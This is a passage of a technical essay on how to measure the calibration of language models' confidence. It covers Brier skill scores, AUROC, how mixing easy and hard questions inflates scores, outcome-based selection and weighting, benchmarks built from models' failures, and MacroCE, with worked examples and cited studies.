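In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) used the Brier skill score to test whether a model's confidence could help programmers decide which AI-written code to check. When models completed single lines of code with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% of the completions passed their tests. The skill score compares a model's Brier score with the score it would get by always stating its average success rate, which depends on the task. GPT-3.5 solved about 72% of the problems in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, so always stating 72% would give a Brier score of 0.20.

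For line completion, GPT-3.5's confidence initially had a skill score of about 0. The score rose to 0.15 when the researchers showed the model a few examples before asking it to judge its own code. They compare this with the German weather service's minimum of 0.05 for a good forecast and with about 0.13 for FiveThirtyEight's World Cup predictions. A skill score depends on how the cases vary in difficulty, so these comparisons give only a rough idea of what is achievable, and the improvement from 0 to 0.15 on one task is better evidence.

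Forecasting tests avoid one difficulty because every model faces the same events, so all of them can be compared with the same reference. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, 40% of which had the answer "yes". Always stating 40% would give a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with a Brier score of 0.227 and a skill score of 0.057. The other four had skill scores from −0.41 to −0.80, with GPT-5.2 the lowest. Using the 42% base rate from Nel's full collection of 1,531 questions would hardly change the result, leaving Claude's skill score at about 0.06.

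The negative scores are doubtful for another reason. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 often seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead. It gave a probability below 50% for only one of the 300 questions. If these had been probabilities of "yes", it should have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65% of the time.

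Nel's tables also suggest that GPT-5.2 gave its confidence in its own answers instead of the probability of "yes". In one table, 28% of its answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong. In another, which treats the figures as probabilities of "yes", only 34% of the events in its top confidence range happened. If the model answered "no" with 95% confidence and was right, the Brier score would have counted that as a confident mistake. GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, since its average of 80% is about 15 points too high even when read as confidence in its own answers, but its skill score of −0.80 probably reflects the misunderstanding more than the quality of its forecasts. Claude stated figures below 50% for more than half the questions, as the instructions required, which may explain some of its lead.

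## How mixing easy and hard questions creates apparent skill

A forecaster who knows only how often an event happens should get a skill score of 0. Hamill and Juras devised a thought experiment in which such forecasters score well above that. They imagined two islands where the weather is so random that forecasters can do no better than know the local climate. Daily maximum temperatures average $\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. To forecast whether tomorrow's maximum will be above zero, each island's forecasters draw 100 random temperatures from their own climate and count how many are above zero.

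These forecasts have no skill when scored on either island alone. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days per island and scored all the days together. Half of the pooled days are above zero, so the reference forecast is 50% on both islands. The forecasters beat it easily because they give higher probabilities on the warm island and lower ones on the cold island.

If, instead of using random draws, they state the exact long-run chance, $p$ on the warm island and $1-p$ on the cold one, their Brier score is $p(1-p)$. The reference's Brier score is 0.25, so their skill score is $1-4p(1-p)=(2p-1)^2$. Their AUROC for separating days above zero from days below is $p$.

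| Average temperatures | Chance of a day above zero | Skill on each island | Pooled skill | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 69% and 31% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 and −1 | 84% and 16% | 0 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 2 and −2 | 98% and 2% | 0 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The forecasters in the bottom row know no more about tomorrow's weather than those in the top row. Forecasters get higher pooled scores for knowing which island they are on. Pooling also makes real improvements harder to see, because when the islands have very different climates, a good forecaster and a mediocre one both score close to 1.

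### The two-group example, pooled and apart

Easy and hard questions can replace the two islands in this example. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are hard. The two-group model assigns 99% confidence to its answer on every easy question and 90% on every hard one, so every comparison within a group is a tie and the AUROC for each group is 0.50.

Over the whole test the model gives 951 right answers and 49 wrong ones, which make 46,599 pairs. Only 10,419 of those pairs come from within a group, and all of them are ties. In 35,640 pairs, a right answer to an easy question beats a wrong answer to a hard one. In the remaining 540, a right answer to a hard question loses to a wrong answer to an easy one. Counting ties as half,

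$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{35{,}640+\tfrac12\times10{,}419}{46{,}599}=0.88$$

Psychologists have measured this effect in people. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, describe an extreme case in which half the images in a visual test are invisible and half are obvious. Someone who guesses on the invisible images with low confidence and gets the obvious ones right with high confidence would have an AUROC of 0.83 just for noticing which images were visible. They then reanalysed an experiment with 31 people whose task varied in difficulty. Using all the trials instead of only those at each person's most common difficulty raised the average AUROC by 0.034 and also raised four other measures of self-knowledge. Difficulty varied only modestly in that experiment, much less than it does between trivia and law school puzzles.

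The Brier skill score of +0.10 on this test is also inflated. The same model scores 0 on the easy questions alone and −0.38 on the hard ones. The combined score compares the model's forecasts with the overall base rate of 95.1%, which is an even worse forecast than the model's 90% on the hard questions, where the model gets 60% right.

### A reference that knows the group

Hamill and Juras propose giving the reference forecast the same knowledge of local climate that the forecasters have. For a language model, that means dividing the questions into strata, or groups of similar difficulty fixed before scoring, and letting the reference state the model's accuracy in each. If stratum $g$ holds a share $w_g$ of the questions and the model gets a share $a_g$ of them right, the skill score becomes

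$$\mathrm{BSS}_{\text{stratified}}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{\sum_g w_g\,a_g(1-a_g)}$$

This reference uses 99% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones, and its Brier score is 0.0329. The model's is 0.0419, so its skill is $1-0.0419/0.0329=-0.27$.

Their other formula computes a skill score for each stratum and then averages the scores, weighting each by the number of questions in its stratum. They compute AUROC the same way.

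$$\mathrm{BSS}_{\text{averaged}}=\sum_g w_g\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Brier}_g}{a_g(1-a_g)}\right),\qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{averaged}}=\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{AUROC}_g$$

Both skill formulas give the expected 0 on the islands, but they disagree in the two-group example. The averaged skill there is $0.9\times0+0.1\times(-0.375)=-0.04$, which looks like a trivial fault. The easy questions have diluted the result again, this time by adding 900 zeros to the average.

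| Share of hard questions | Pooled AUROC | Skill against one base rate | Skill against each group's base rate | Average of the groups' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Half | 0.80 | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.19 |
| One tenth | 0.88 | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.04 |
| One hundredth | 0.64 | +0.04 | −0.07 | −0.004 |

Easy questions also dilute the skill score computed with the stratified reference, but it takes more of them. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025) show why the two versions differ in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*. They write the overall skill as a weighted sum of the skill in each subset of the data. A subset's weight is its share of the cases multiplied by the ratio of the reference's error in that subset to its error overall. The reference's Brier score is 0.24 on hard questions and 0.0099 on easy ones, so a hard question counts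 about 24 times as much as an easy one. The hard tenth of the test therefore has 73% of the total weight, and its skill of −0.375 contributes −0.27 to the overall skill. In the plain average it has only 10% of the weight.

Such uneven weights can mislead in other cases. Richling and colleagues give an example with two equally large subsets, where the reference's error is about ten times larger in the second. Halving the forecaster's error in the first subset raises the overall skill from 0.09 to 0.13, while halving the error in the second subset instead raises the skill to 0.51.

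Hamill and Juras found the same thing in a second pair of islands, where the forecasts were useless on one and good on the other. They used Gilbert's score, which ignores correct forecasts of no event. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the pooled score was 0.19, roughly midway between the islands' own scores of 0.00 and 0.42. When they made the event about nine times as common on the island with good forecasts, the useless forecasts had little effect on the pooled score, which rose to 0.50, almost the same as that island's own 0.53.

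The same thing happens with real rainfall forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts across the United States. Gilbert's score was 0.415 when they put every location in one table, but about 0.28 when they sorted locations into six groups by how often it rained, scored each group and averaged the results. Forecasts were better in wet places, which supplied most of the hits.

Averaging AUROC across groups also requires a choice of weights. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) studied a model that predicts death after brain injury, using 2,081 patients in 35 European hospitals. Its measure, the concordance index, extends AUROC to survival times. The index was 0.80 over all patients. The average of the hospitals' own values was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 when hospitals with more precise estimates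 got more weight, so the choice of weights determined whether it was below or above the pooled value. In the two-group example the choice makes no difference because both groups have an AUROC of 0.50, but real strata will rarely have equal AUROCs.

When there are only a few strata, the simplest remedy is to report the score for each, here 0 for easy questions and −0.38 for hard ones. Scores for small strata are noisy, and a base rate estimated from the test itself fits a small stratum too well, which makes the model look worse than it is. Hamill and Juras also recommend checking whether a forecaster who knows only the local base rates scores 0, which any benchmark could do. The two-group model without its overconfidence is such a forecaster, and it gets a skill score of 0.29 against the single base rate, so a model can get nearly a third of the maximum score just by recognising which questions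 are hard.

### Is recognising a hard question a skill?

A defender of the pooled score would say that telling easy questions from hard ones is a skill, and a useful one. Suppose someone asks the two-group model all 1,000 questions and has time to check 100 answers. Checking the ones with 90% confidence catches 40 of the 49 errors, while checking 100 at random catches about five. Similarly, knowing which island is warmer doesn't help islanders predict tomorrow's weather, but it does help a traveller choose between the islands.

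Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, sampled many answers to each question from five reasoning models and measured certainty from the token probabilities. For every model, certainty was a better guide to which questions the model tended to get right than to which answers to a given question were right. They then used certainty early in a response to decide how many answers to sample, and certainty near the end to weight the answers in a vote. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, against 78.7% for a plain vote over 256 answers, and generated less than a fifth as much text. Most of that reduction came from generating less text for questions that looked easy.

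The defence fails when all the choices lie within one stratum. Someone who brings the model only hard questions sees 90% every time and can't tell which answers to check. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) studied the extreme case, a choice between several answers to the same question, in nine models. It compared four ways of getting a model's confidence in each answer, all adjusted to improve calibration, and used that confidence to weight the answers in a vote. Asking the model for a plain 0 or 1 gave the best ECE, 0.005, but given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, this method favoured the right one only 52% of the time. Using the probability that the model assigned to the 1 gave a worse ECE, 0.030, but favoured the right answer 62% of the time. It also saved 46% of the computing in the vote, compared with 10% for the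 plain 0 or 1.

Even where the pooled skill is useful, it may be weak evidence of the model's knowledge of itself. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how much of this skill a predictor could match without access to the model's internal state. They trained a classifier to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would get right, using only a summary of the question made by a separate text model with 22.7 million parameters. It reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of questions. On ParaRel, where Llama's accuracy varies greatly by subject, it scored 0.83, while a classifier that read Llama's internal activations scored 0.89. When the test questions came from subjects absent from the training data, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70, respectively. The advantage from reading the activations grew from 6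 points to 13, but both classifiers lost much of their apparent skill.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by asking 20 models whether they could answer each question, then asking one or two models per test the same thing 20 times. In six of seven cases, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgments did, and the seventh was nearly a tie. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o's judgments predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the group's average. The models' judgments seem to reflect which questions are generally hard, but little about each model's particular strengths. The study used only yes-or-no judgments, and a finer scale might reveal more.

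The pooled score is still correct, but the versions measure different things, as these figures show for the test in which one tenth of the questions are hard.

| Score | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.88 | Does confidence rank right answers above wrong ones across this whole mix of questions? |
| AUROC within groups | 0.50 | Does it do so among questions of similar difficulty? |
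| Skill against one base rate | +0.10 | Is the model's confidence better than stating its overall accuracy every time? |
| Skill against each group's base rate | −0.27 | Is it better than stating the model's accuracy at each level of difficulty? |
| Average of the groups' skill | −0.04 | How much skill does the model have in the group of a randomly chosen question? |

The pooled AUROC is useful to a company that routes doubtful answers to human staff, provided its customers ask the same mix of questions as the test, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model can spot its own mistakes needs the AUROC within groups.

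### English and 16 African languages

The choice of version can change the answer to a substantive question, as Grimbly found when comparing languages. The main test has 500 four-option exam questions in English, which professional translators translated into 16 African languages. Seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered them, with confidence taken from token probabilities. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Accuracy in the African languages was also half that in English, so the models may be worse at judging their own reliability in those languages, or the questions may just be harder for them there.

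Lower accuracy doesn't reduce AUROC by itself. When Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until accuracy matched the African level, the AUROC gap stayed the same, because random removal doesn't change the spread of confidence among right or wrong answers. AUROC does depend on which questions remain, and on the hardest tenth of the English questions it was only 0.54.

Grimbly therefore compared the languages in two ways. One started with the hardest English questions and added easier ones until English accuracy fell to the level of the African languages. The gap went from 0.22 in favor of English to 0.015 in favor of the African languages, a difference that chance could explain. On all questions, calibration was worse in the African languages than in English, with ECE 0.19 higher. But it was better than on the hard English questions, with ECE 0.09 lower, as the models answered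 many of those confidently and wrongly.

The other comparison used a stratified AUROC. Grimbly sorted the questions into ten equal groups by their difficulty in English, calculated AUROC for each language within each group, and averaged the ten results for each language. This removes any increase in AUROC that comes from giving easy questions higher confidence than hard ones. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how Grimbly rated difficulty and weighted the groups.

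One method thus suggests that difficulty explains nearly everything, and the other that it explains little. Neither settles the cause. The first compares African confidence with English confidence at its worst, so a real weakness in the African languages could go unnoticed. The hard English questions also differ in content, with trivia about world facts making up 37% of the harder ones but 21% of the full test. (Matching on accuracy has further problems, because it selects questions partly by their outcomes.)

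The second comparison equalises difficulty only in English. A question that is easy in English can be very hard in Wolof, and in the four easiest groups, accuracy was 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages. Across models and groups, the gap in AUROC closely followed the gap in accuracy (correlation 0.86) and was near zero where accuracy was equal. The near-zero gap is weak evidence that difficulty is the explanation, because accuracy was mostly equal on questions where both languages were close to guessing, and on such questions confidence can hardly separate right answers from wrong ones in any language.

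Machine translation of the African questions into English narrowed the gap at equal English difficulty by about a quarter, from 0.18 to 0.14, in the eight smaller models. But translation also raised accuracy by 9 points, so this result doesn't separate the two explanations either. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw gap and the gap adjusted for difficulty, and stating which questions and difficulty score they are based on.

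### How many questions the model can still answer

Someone deciding whether to offer a model in Swahili or Igbo may not need to know the cause. Grimbly's measure for that decision, coverage-to-match-risk, supposes that the model answers its most confident questions first and passes the rest to a person. If $r(\kappa)$ is the error rate when it answers a share $\kappa$ of the questions, and $r_{\text{English}}$ its error rate on all the English questions, then

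$$\mathrm{C2MR}=\max\{\kappa:\ r(\kappa)\le r_{\text{English}}\}$$

Suppose a model gets 70% right in English and 35% in another language. If it ranked its 100 answers in the other language perfectly, it could give the 35 right ones and 15 wrong ones before its error rate passed 30%, for a coverage of 0.50. With a worse ranking, it would reach that limit after fewer answers.

Across the seven models and 16 languages, coverage was 0.076, with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.104. Perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised coverage to 0.508. Low accuracy therefore accounts for a little over half of the shortfall from full coverage, and poor ranking accounts for the rest. Coverage was highest in Swahili, at about 0.20, and below 0.10 in most languages.

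Grimbly recalibrated each model separately for each language. This cut ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, which on its own would suggest the problem was solved, but coverage on the questions held back for testing was still 0.075. This recalibration changes the confidence figures without changing their order, so the model still answers the same questions first. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model with well-calibrated confidence has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

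Coverage has the advantage of showing what share of questions a model can answer at a given error rate, but it also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. At an error rate of 1%, the two-group model can answer 90% of a test when a tenth of the questions are hard, 50% when half are hard, and none when all are hard. Grimbly's figures also use a threshold chosen after the outcomes were known. A deployed system would have to set its threshold using earlier questions, and at 8% coverage, where only the few most confident answers count, a small error in the threshold could change the result considerably.

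## What goes wrong when questions are chosen or weighted by outcome

If easy questions hide a model's faults, a tester can drop them or give wrong answers more weight. This works if the tester decides which questions are hard before seeing the model's answers, but it goes wrong if the tester calls questions hard because the model failed them.

Suppose a developer corrects the two-group model so that it states 99% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, and is right exactly that often. On 1,000 questions, 100 of them hard, it gives 49 wrong answers. A tester who scores only those 49 will find an average confidence of 67% and an accuracy of 0%, so the ECE is 0.67 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. The model can't distinguish these 49 answers from others like them, so it could reach an ECE of 0 on this test only by stating 0% for every answer, including the 951 right ones.

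### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the public mostly judges weather and economic forecasts after something extreme has happened. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists who had not warned people of the L'Aquila earthquake, though Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted them. If forecasts are judged only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy.

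Their simulation compares three forecasters to show how large this effect can be. Each outcome comes from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean $\mu$ that changes from case to case. The first forecaster knows $\mu$ and forecasts it, which is the best possible forecast. The second always forecasts the long-run average of 0. The third, an "extremist", knows $\mu$ but always adds 2.5 to it.

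| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $\mu$ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | $\mu+2.5$ | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's across all cases, but it is the smallest of the three forecasters' errors on the extreme cases. The same reversal occurs when the forecasters give full probability distributions and the researchers use the log score. The reversal disappears when $\mu$ determines the outcome closely enough, so the dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict.

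Weighting cases by outcome does the same damage as selecting them. As Lerch and colleagues explain, a proper score stops being proper when someone multiplies it by a weight that depends on what happened. The Brier score shows why. If right answers have weight $w_1$ and wrong ones $w_0$, a model that states $p$ when its true chance of being right is $q$ has an expected penalty of

$$w_1\,q(1-p)^2+w_0\,(1-q)p^2$$

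and this is smallest at

$$p^*=\frac{w_1q}{w_1q+w_0(1-q)}$$

If wrong answers count nine times as much as right ones, a model with a 90% chance of being right gets its best score by stating 50% confidence. If only wrong answers count ($w_1 = 0$), it always gets its best score by stating 0%.

A weight that depends only on the question multiplies both terms equally and leaves $p^*=q$, so a tester can safely count every logic puzzle double. A tester can also safely group answers by stated confidence, because a calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, whatever other answers the tester leaves out.

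*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that even reporting right and wrong answers separately can mislead. The corrected two-group model has an average confidence of 67% on its wrong answers and 97% on its right ones. It therefore seems overconfident when wrong and slightly underconfident when right, even though it is calibrated.

Some proper scores emphasise extremes by weighting ranges of possible outcomes chosen beforehand, rather than the outcome that occurred. In the simulation, these scores ranked the perfect forecaster first again. But they brought little benefit over ordinary scores. When Lerch and colleagues tested how often each score identified the better of two forecasts, the unweighted log score did much better than the weighted ones at the most extreme thresholds.

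### Trick questions

Psychologists had a similar argument about human overconfidence. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed a theory to explain overconfidence and the hard-easy effect, and to predict when both would appear, disappear or reverse. They argued that people answer general-knowledge questions using cues learned from experience, and that their confidence reflects how often a cue works. On this account, an experimenter who picks questions on which the cue fails will make people look overconfident.

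Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by choosing the better-known one. This works for 80% of pairs, so the person states 80% confidence. On 100 pairs drawn at random, about 80 answers will be right. If a psychologist adds 100 pairs like San Francisco and San Jose, where the less famous city is larger, about 80 of the 200 answers, or 40%, will be right. The person now looks 40 points overconfident, even though their stated confidence still matches their accuracy on randomly drawn pairs.

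People can often see that an ordinary hard question is hard and lower their confidence, but a trick question looks easy.

Selection doesn't explain all human overconfidence. In the studies with randomly sampled questions that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, the hard-easy effect was weaker but still present before they corrected for chance and for the limits of the scale. Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remains when the questions are representative. When a language model is tested, a gap between its confidence and accuracy can therefore come from the model, from how the questions were chosen, or from both.

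### Benchmarks built from models' failures

Several well-known benchmarks contain questions that their makers kept because models had answered them incorrectly. The effect on calibration depends on whether models repeat their mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and 900 are right. A tester keeps only the 100 questions the model got wrong and asks it those questions again.

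If each answer independently had a 90% chance of being right, the model will now get about 90 of the 100 right and still look calibrated. If it reliably gave the right answer to 900 questions and had firm misconceptions about the rest, it will get all 100 wrong again with 90% confidence, for an ECE of 0.90. Real models fall between these extremes. The more a different model shares the first model's misconceptions, the more the selection will hurt its results.

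SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, used a fairly mild filter. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4, but near the end GPT-3.5 replaced one of them to make the questions slightly easier.

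Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models, to check that the set wasn't hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% of all questions right, against 38% for GPT-4o. Claude declined to answer about a third of the questions and got 44% of the rest right, while GPT-4o declined almost none. The questions therefore seem hard for models in general.

The OpenAI models tested for calibration on SimpleQA consistently overstated their confidence. The way the questions were selected probably contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence, o1-preview was roughly calibrated on the same questions. If selection alone had caused the overconfidence, it should have affected this measure too.

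*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 specialised academic questions, used a much stricter filter. The researchers tested every submission on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested those without images on two more OpenAI models. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. The researchers say the low scores on the finished exam are partly by design. They measured calibration with RMS error.

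| Model | Used in the filter | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6 | 88 |
| o1 | yes | 8.0 | 83 |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | no | 13.4 | 80 |

Calibration errors average 86% for the models used to filter the questions and about 80% for the others. Being used in the filter therefore made little difference by itself, although the models may share many misconceptions.

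When almost every answer is wrong, calibration error mostly measures average confidence. Two details of the scoring could raise the error further. The grader, a language model, was instructed to record 100% confidence whenever a response gave no figure, whereas ConfidenceBench records 25% for a refusal. The answer key is also uncertain, since an audit put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is scored as badly overconfident.

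The filter tends to collect questions with wrong answer keys, because models' answers rarely match those keys. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed, about 16% of the questions that reached human reviewers would have had wrong keys.

Phan and colleagues argue that models should recognise when questions exceed their abilities. This is fair, because many of these questions are visibly hard. One is about how many tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A model that is nearly certain of its answer to such a question has not simply mistaken it for an easy one. But the exam can't show how overconfident models are on specialised questions in general, because the filter removed the questions they had answered correctly.

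The calibration figures also don't measure how often a model hallucinates, though Phan and colleagues call them indicative of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two counterexamples. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the maximum error.

The test of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures gives cleaner evidence of overconfidence on hard problems. The model picked the conjectures based on its own forecasts, not the outcomes, so a calibrated model would have passed. Khaitan and colleagues report that it solved two of the 42 conjectures it had given a 50% to 59% chance, and three of the eight it had given an 80% to 89% chance.

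### Comparing models at matched accuracy

Some researchers weight answers by outcome to make comparisons between models fairer. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy gaps and ECE gaps, so they asked which model would look better calibrated if both were equally accurate. They propose three ways to find out.

The instance-aligned comparison keeps only questions that both models got right or both got wrong. With $z_i=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the set is

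$$D_{\mathrm{IA}}=\{\,i:\ z_i^{(A)}=z_i^{(B)}\,\}$$

The two models have the same accuracy on this set by construction. The set contained 55% to 93% of the questions in their tests, with a median of 78%.

The distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but reweights the answers of the more accurate model, A, until its accuracy equals B's. If the accuracies are $a_A$ and $a_B$, the weights are

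$$w_i=\begin{cases}a_B/a_A & \text{if A's answer is right}\\(1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if A's answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

In the candidate-aligned comparison, both models judge the same answers. For each question, the researchers pool the answers of A and B into a set $U_i$, and each model $m$ gives a probability $e_i^{(m)}(s)$ that answer $s$ is correct. With $y_i(s)$ as the true label, the Brier score is

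$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\mathrm{CA}}(m)=\frac{1}{\sum_i|U_i|}\sum_i\sum_{s\in U_i}\bigl(e_i^{(m)}(s)-y_i(s)\bigr)^2$$

They applied all three to small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, and to Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models with more and less reasoning. The questions came from two factual sets (FreshQA and TriviaQA) and three reasoning sets (GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro). They measured confidence using the percentages the models stated, the probability a model gave to "true" when judging its own answer, and agreement among ten samples.

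Alignment reversed the raw ranking in 265 of 720 comparisons. The reversal rate reached 53% in some comparisons by model size, including those using the distribution-aligned ECE of stated confidence. In comparisons by reasoning mode, it reached 65% for sampling agreement in the candidate-aligned version. Many of these reversals could be due to chance. For ECE, 86 of the 120 combinations of model pair, question set and confidence method had at least one reversal, but only 31 had one in which both the raw difference and the opposite aligned difference were statistically clear.

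The stated-confidence results for two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA depend heavily on the method. The smaller model got 41% of the questions right and the larger one 72%.

| Comparison | ECE, 7 billion parameters | ECE, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model's 12-point advantage becomes a 7-point disadvantage after reweighting, but hardly changes when both models judge the same answers.

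Reweighting by outcome can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. One example is a model that states 90% for every answer and is right 90% of the time. To bring its accuracy down to 60%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.67 and each wrong one a weight of 4. Its confidence is still 90%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30 and its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.33. The two-group model gets the same scores on hard questions, where it really is 30 points overconfident. A less accurate model that states 60% and is right 60% of the time keeps its ECE of 0, so the comparison favours it even though both models are perfectly calibrated.

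This is the forecaster's dilemma again. With those weights, the formula for $p^*$ gives 60% as the best report for a model whose true chance of being right is 90%.

The instance-aligned comparison also distorts calibration, but in this example it penalises the other model. Suppose the stronger model is right wherever the weaker one is, and on another 30% of the questions. The comparison drops that 30%, and on the rest both models are right 86% of the time. The stronger model then looks 4 points overconfident and the weaker one 26 points underconfident. Yang and colleagues found that in 79% of cases the two methods agreed about whether the raw ranking reversed. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the methods' errors can run in opposite directions, but it doesn't make either method a measure of calibration.

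In an appendix, Yang and colleagues justify the weights by analogy with causal inference. If the patients who received a drug are younger than those who did not, researchers can reweight the patients so that the two groups match in age before comparing their health. In the analogy, the choice of model is the treatment, the correctness of the answer is the patient's age, and the calibration error is the patient's health.

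Adjusting for correctness differs from adjusting for age in a drug trial, because the choice of model affects whether an answer is right, while a drug doesn't change a patient's age. Calibration compares a model's confidence with its correctness, so adjusting for correctness also removes part of what the researchers want to measure.

The problem comes from an assumption, stated in the appendix, that confidence on right answers and confidence on wrong answers each stay comparable when accuracy shifts. A calibrated model violates this assumption. If harder questions lowered its accuracy from 90% to 60%, its confidence would also fall, on both right and wrong answers. The assumption fits Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly changed with difficulty in the age-at-death test, but not DeepSeek-R1, whose confidence tracked difficulty closely.

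The study shows that raw ECE rankings are fragile when models differ in accuracy. The weighted scores also reflect how confident each model is when it is wrong, which matters to anyone who might act on a confident mistake. But these scores can't show which model is better calibrated.

The candidate-aligned comparison avoids the problem because it doesn't select or weight answers by whether they are correct. A model that reports its true probabilities gets the best expected Brier score. However, the comparison tests a different ability, judging supplied answers, including a rival's. Yang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned version as the default and the candidate-aligned one only as a diagnostic. Swapping these roles would be safer for finding out which model states more accurate probabilities.

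### MacroCE and the reward for extreme confidence

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, also wanted a score that easy questions couldn't dilute and that didn't reward stating much the same confidence for every answer. Their macro-average calibration error, or MacroCE, gives the $n_1$ right answers and the $n_0$ wrong ones equal influence:

$$\mathrm{MacroCE}=\frac12\left[\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{right}}(1-p_i)+\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{wrong}}p_i\right]$$

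This score is (1 − d)/2, where d is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. A model that gives every answer the same confidence always scores 0.5, so reporting the base rate as its confidence no longer helps.

The formula also shows that MacroCE rewards confidences of 0 and 1 over true probabilities. On a large test with accuracy $a$, the expected contribution of an answer that has a chance $q$ of being right is proportional to

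$$\frac{q(1-p)}{a}+\frac{(1-q)\,p}{1-a}$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its minimum is at one end of the scale. The best report is 100% if $q$ is above $a$ and 0% if it is below. On a test where the model gets 95% right, the best report for an answer with a 90% chance of being right is therefore 0%.

The two-group example shows the result when one tenth of the questions are hard.

| Confidence on easy and hard questions | ECE | Brier score | MacroCE |
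|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 90% (overconfident) | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.47 |
| 99% and 60% (true probabilities) | 0 | 0.033 | 0.35 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.12 |

MacroCE correctly gives the calibrated model a better score than the overconfident one. But it gives by far the best score to a model that reports 0% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time.

Si and colleagues partly intended this. They chose absolute rather than squared errors because squared errors favour middling confidence, which they consider less useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. They acknowledge that some applications need middling confidence to express uncertainty.

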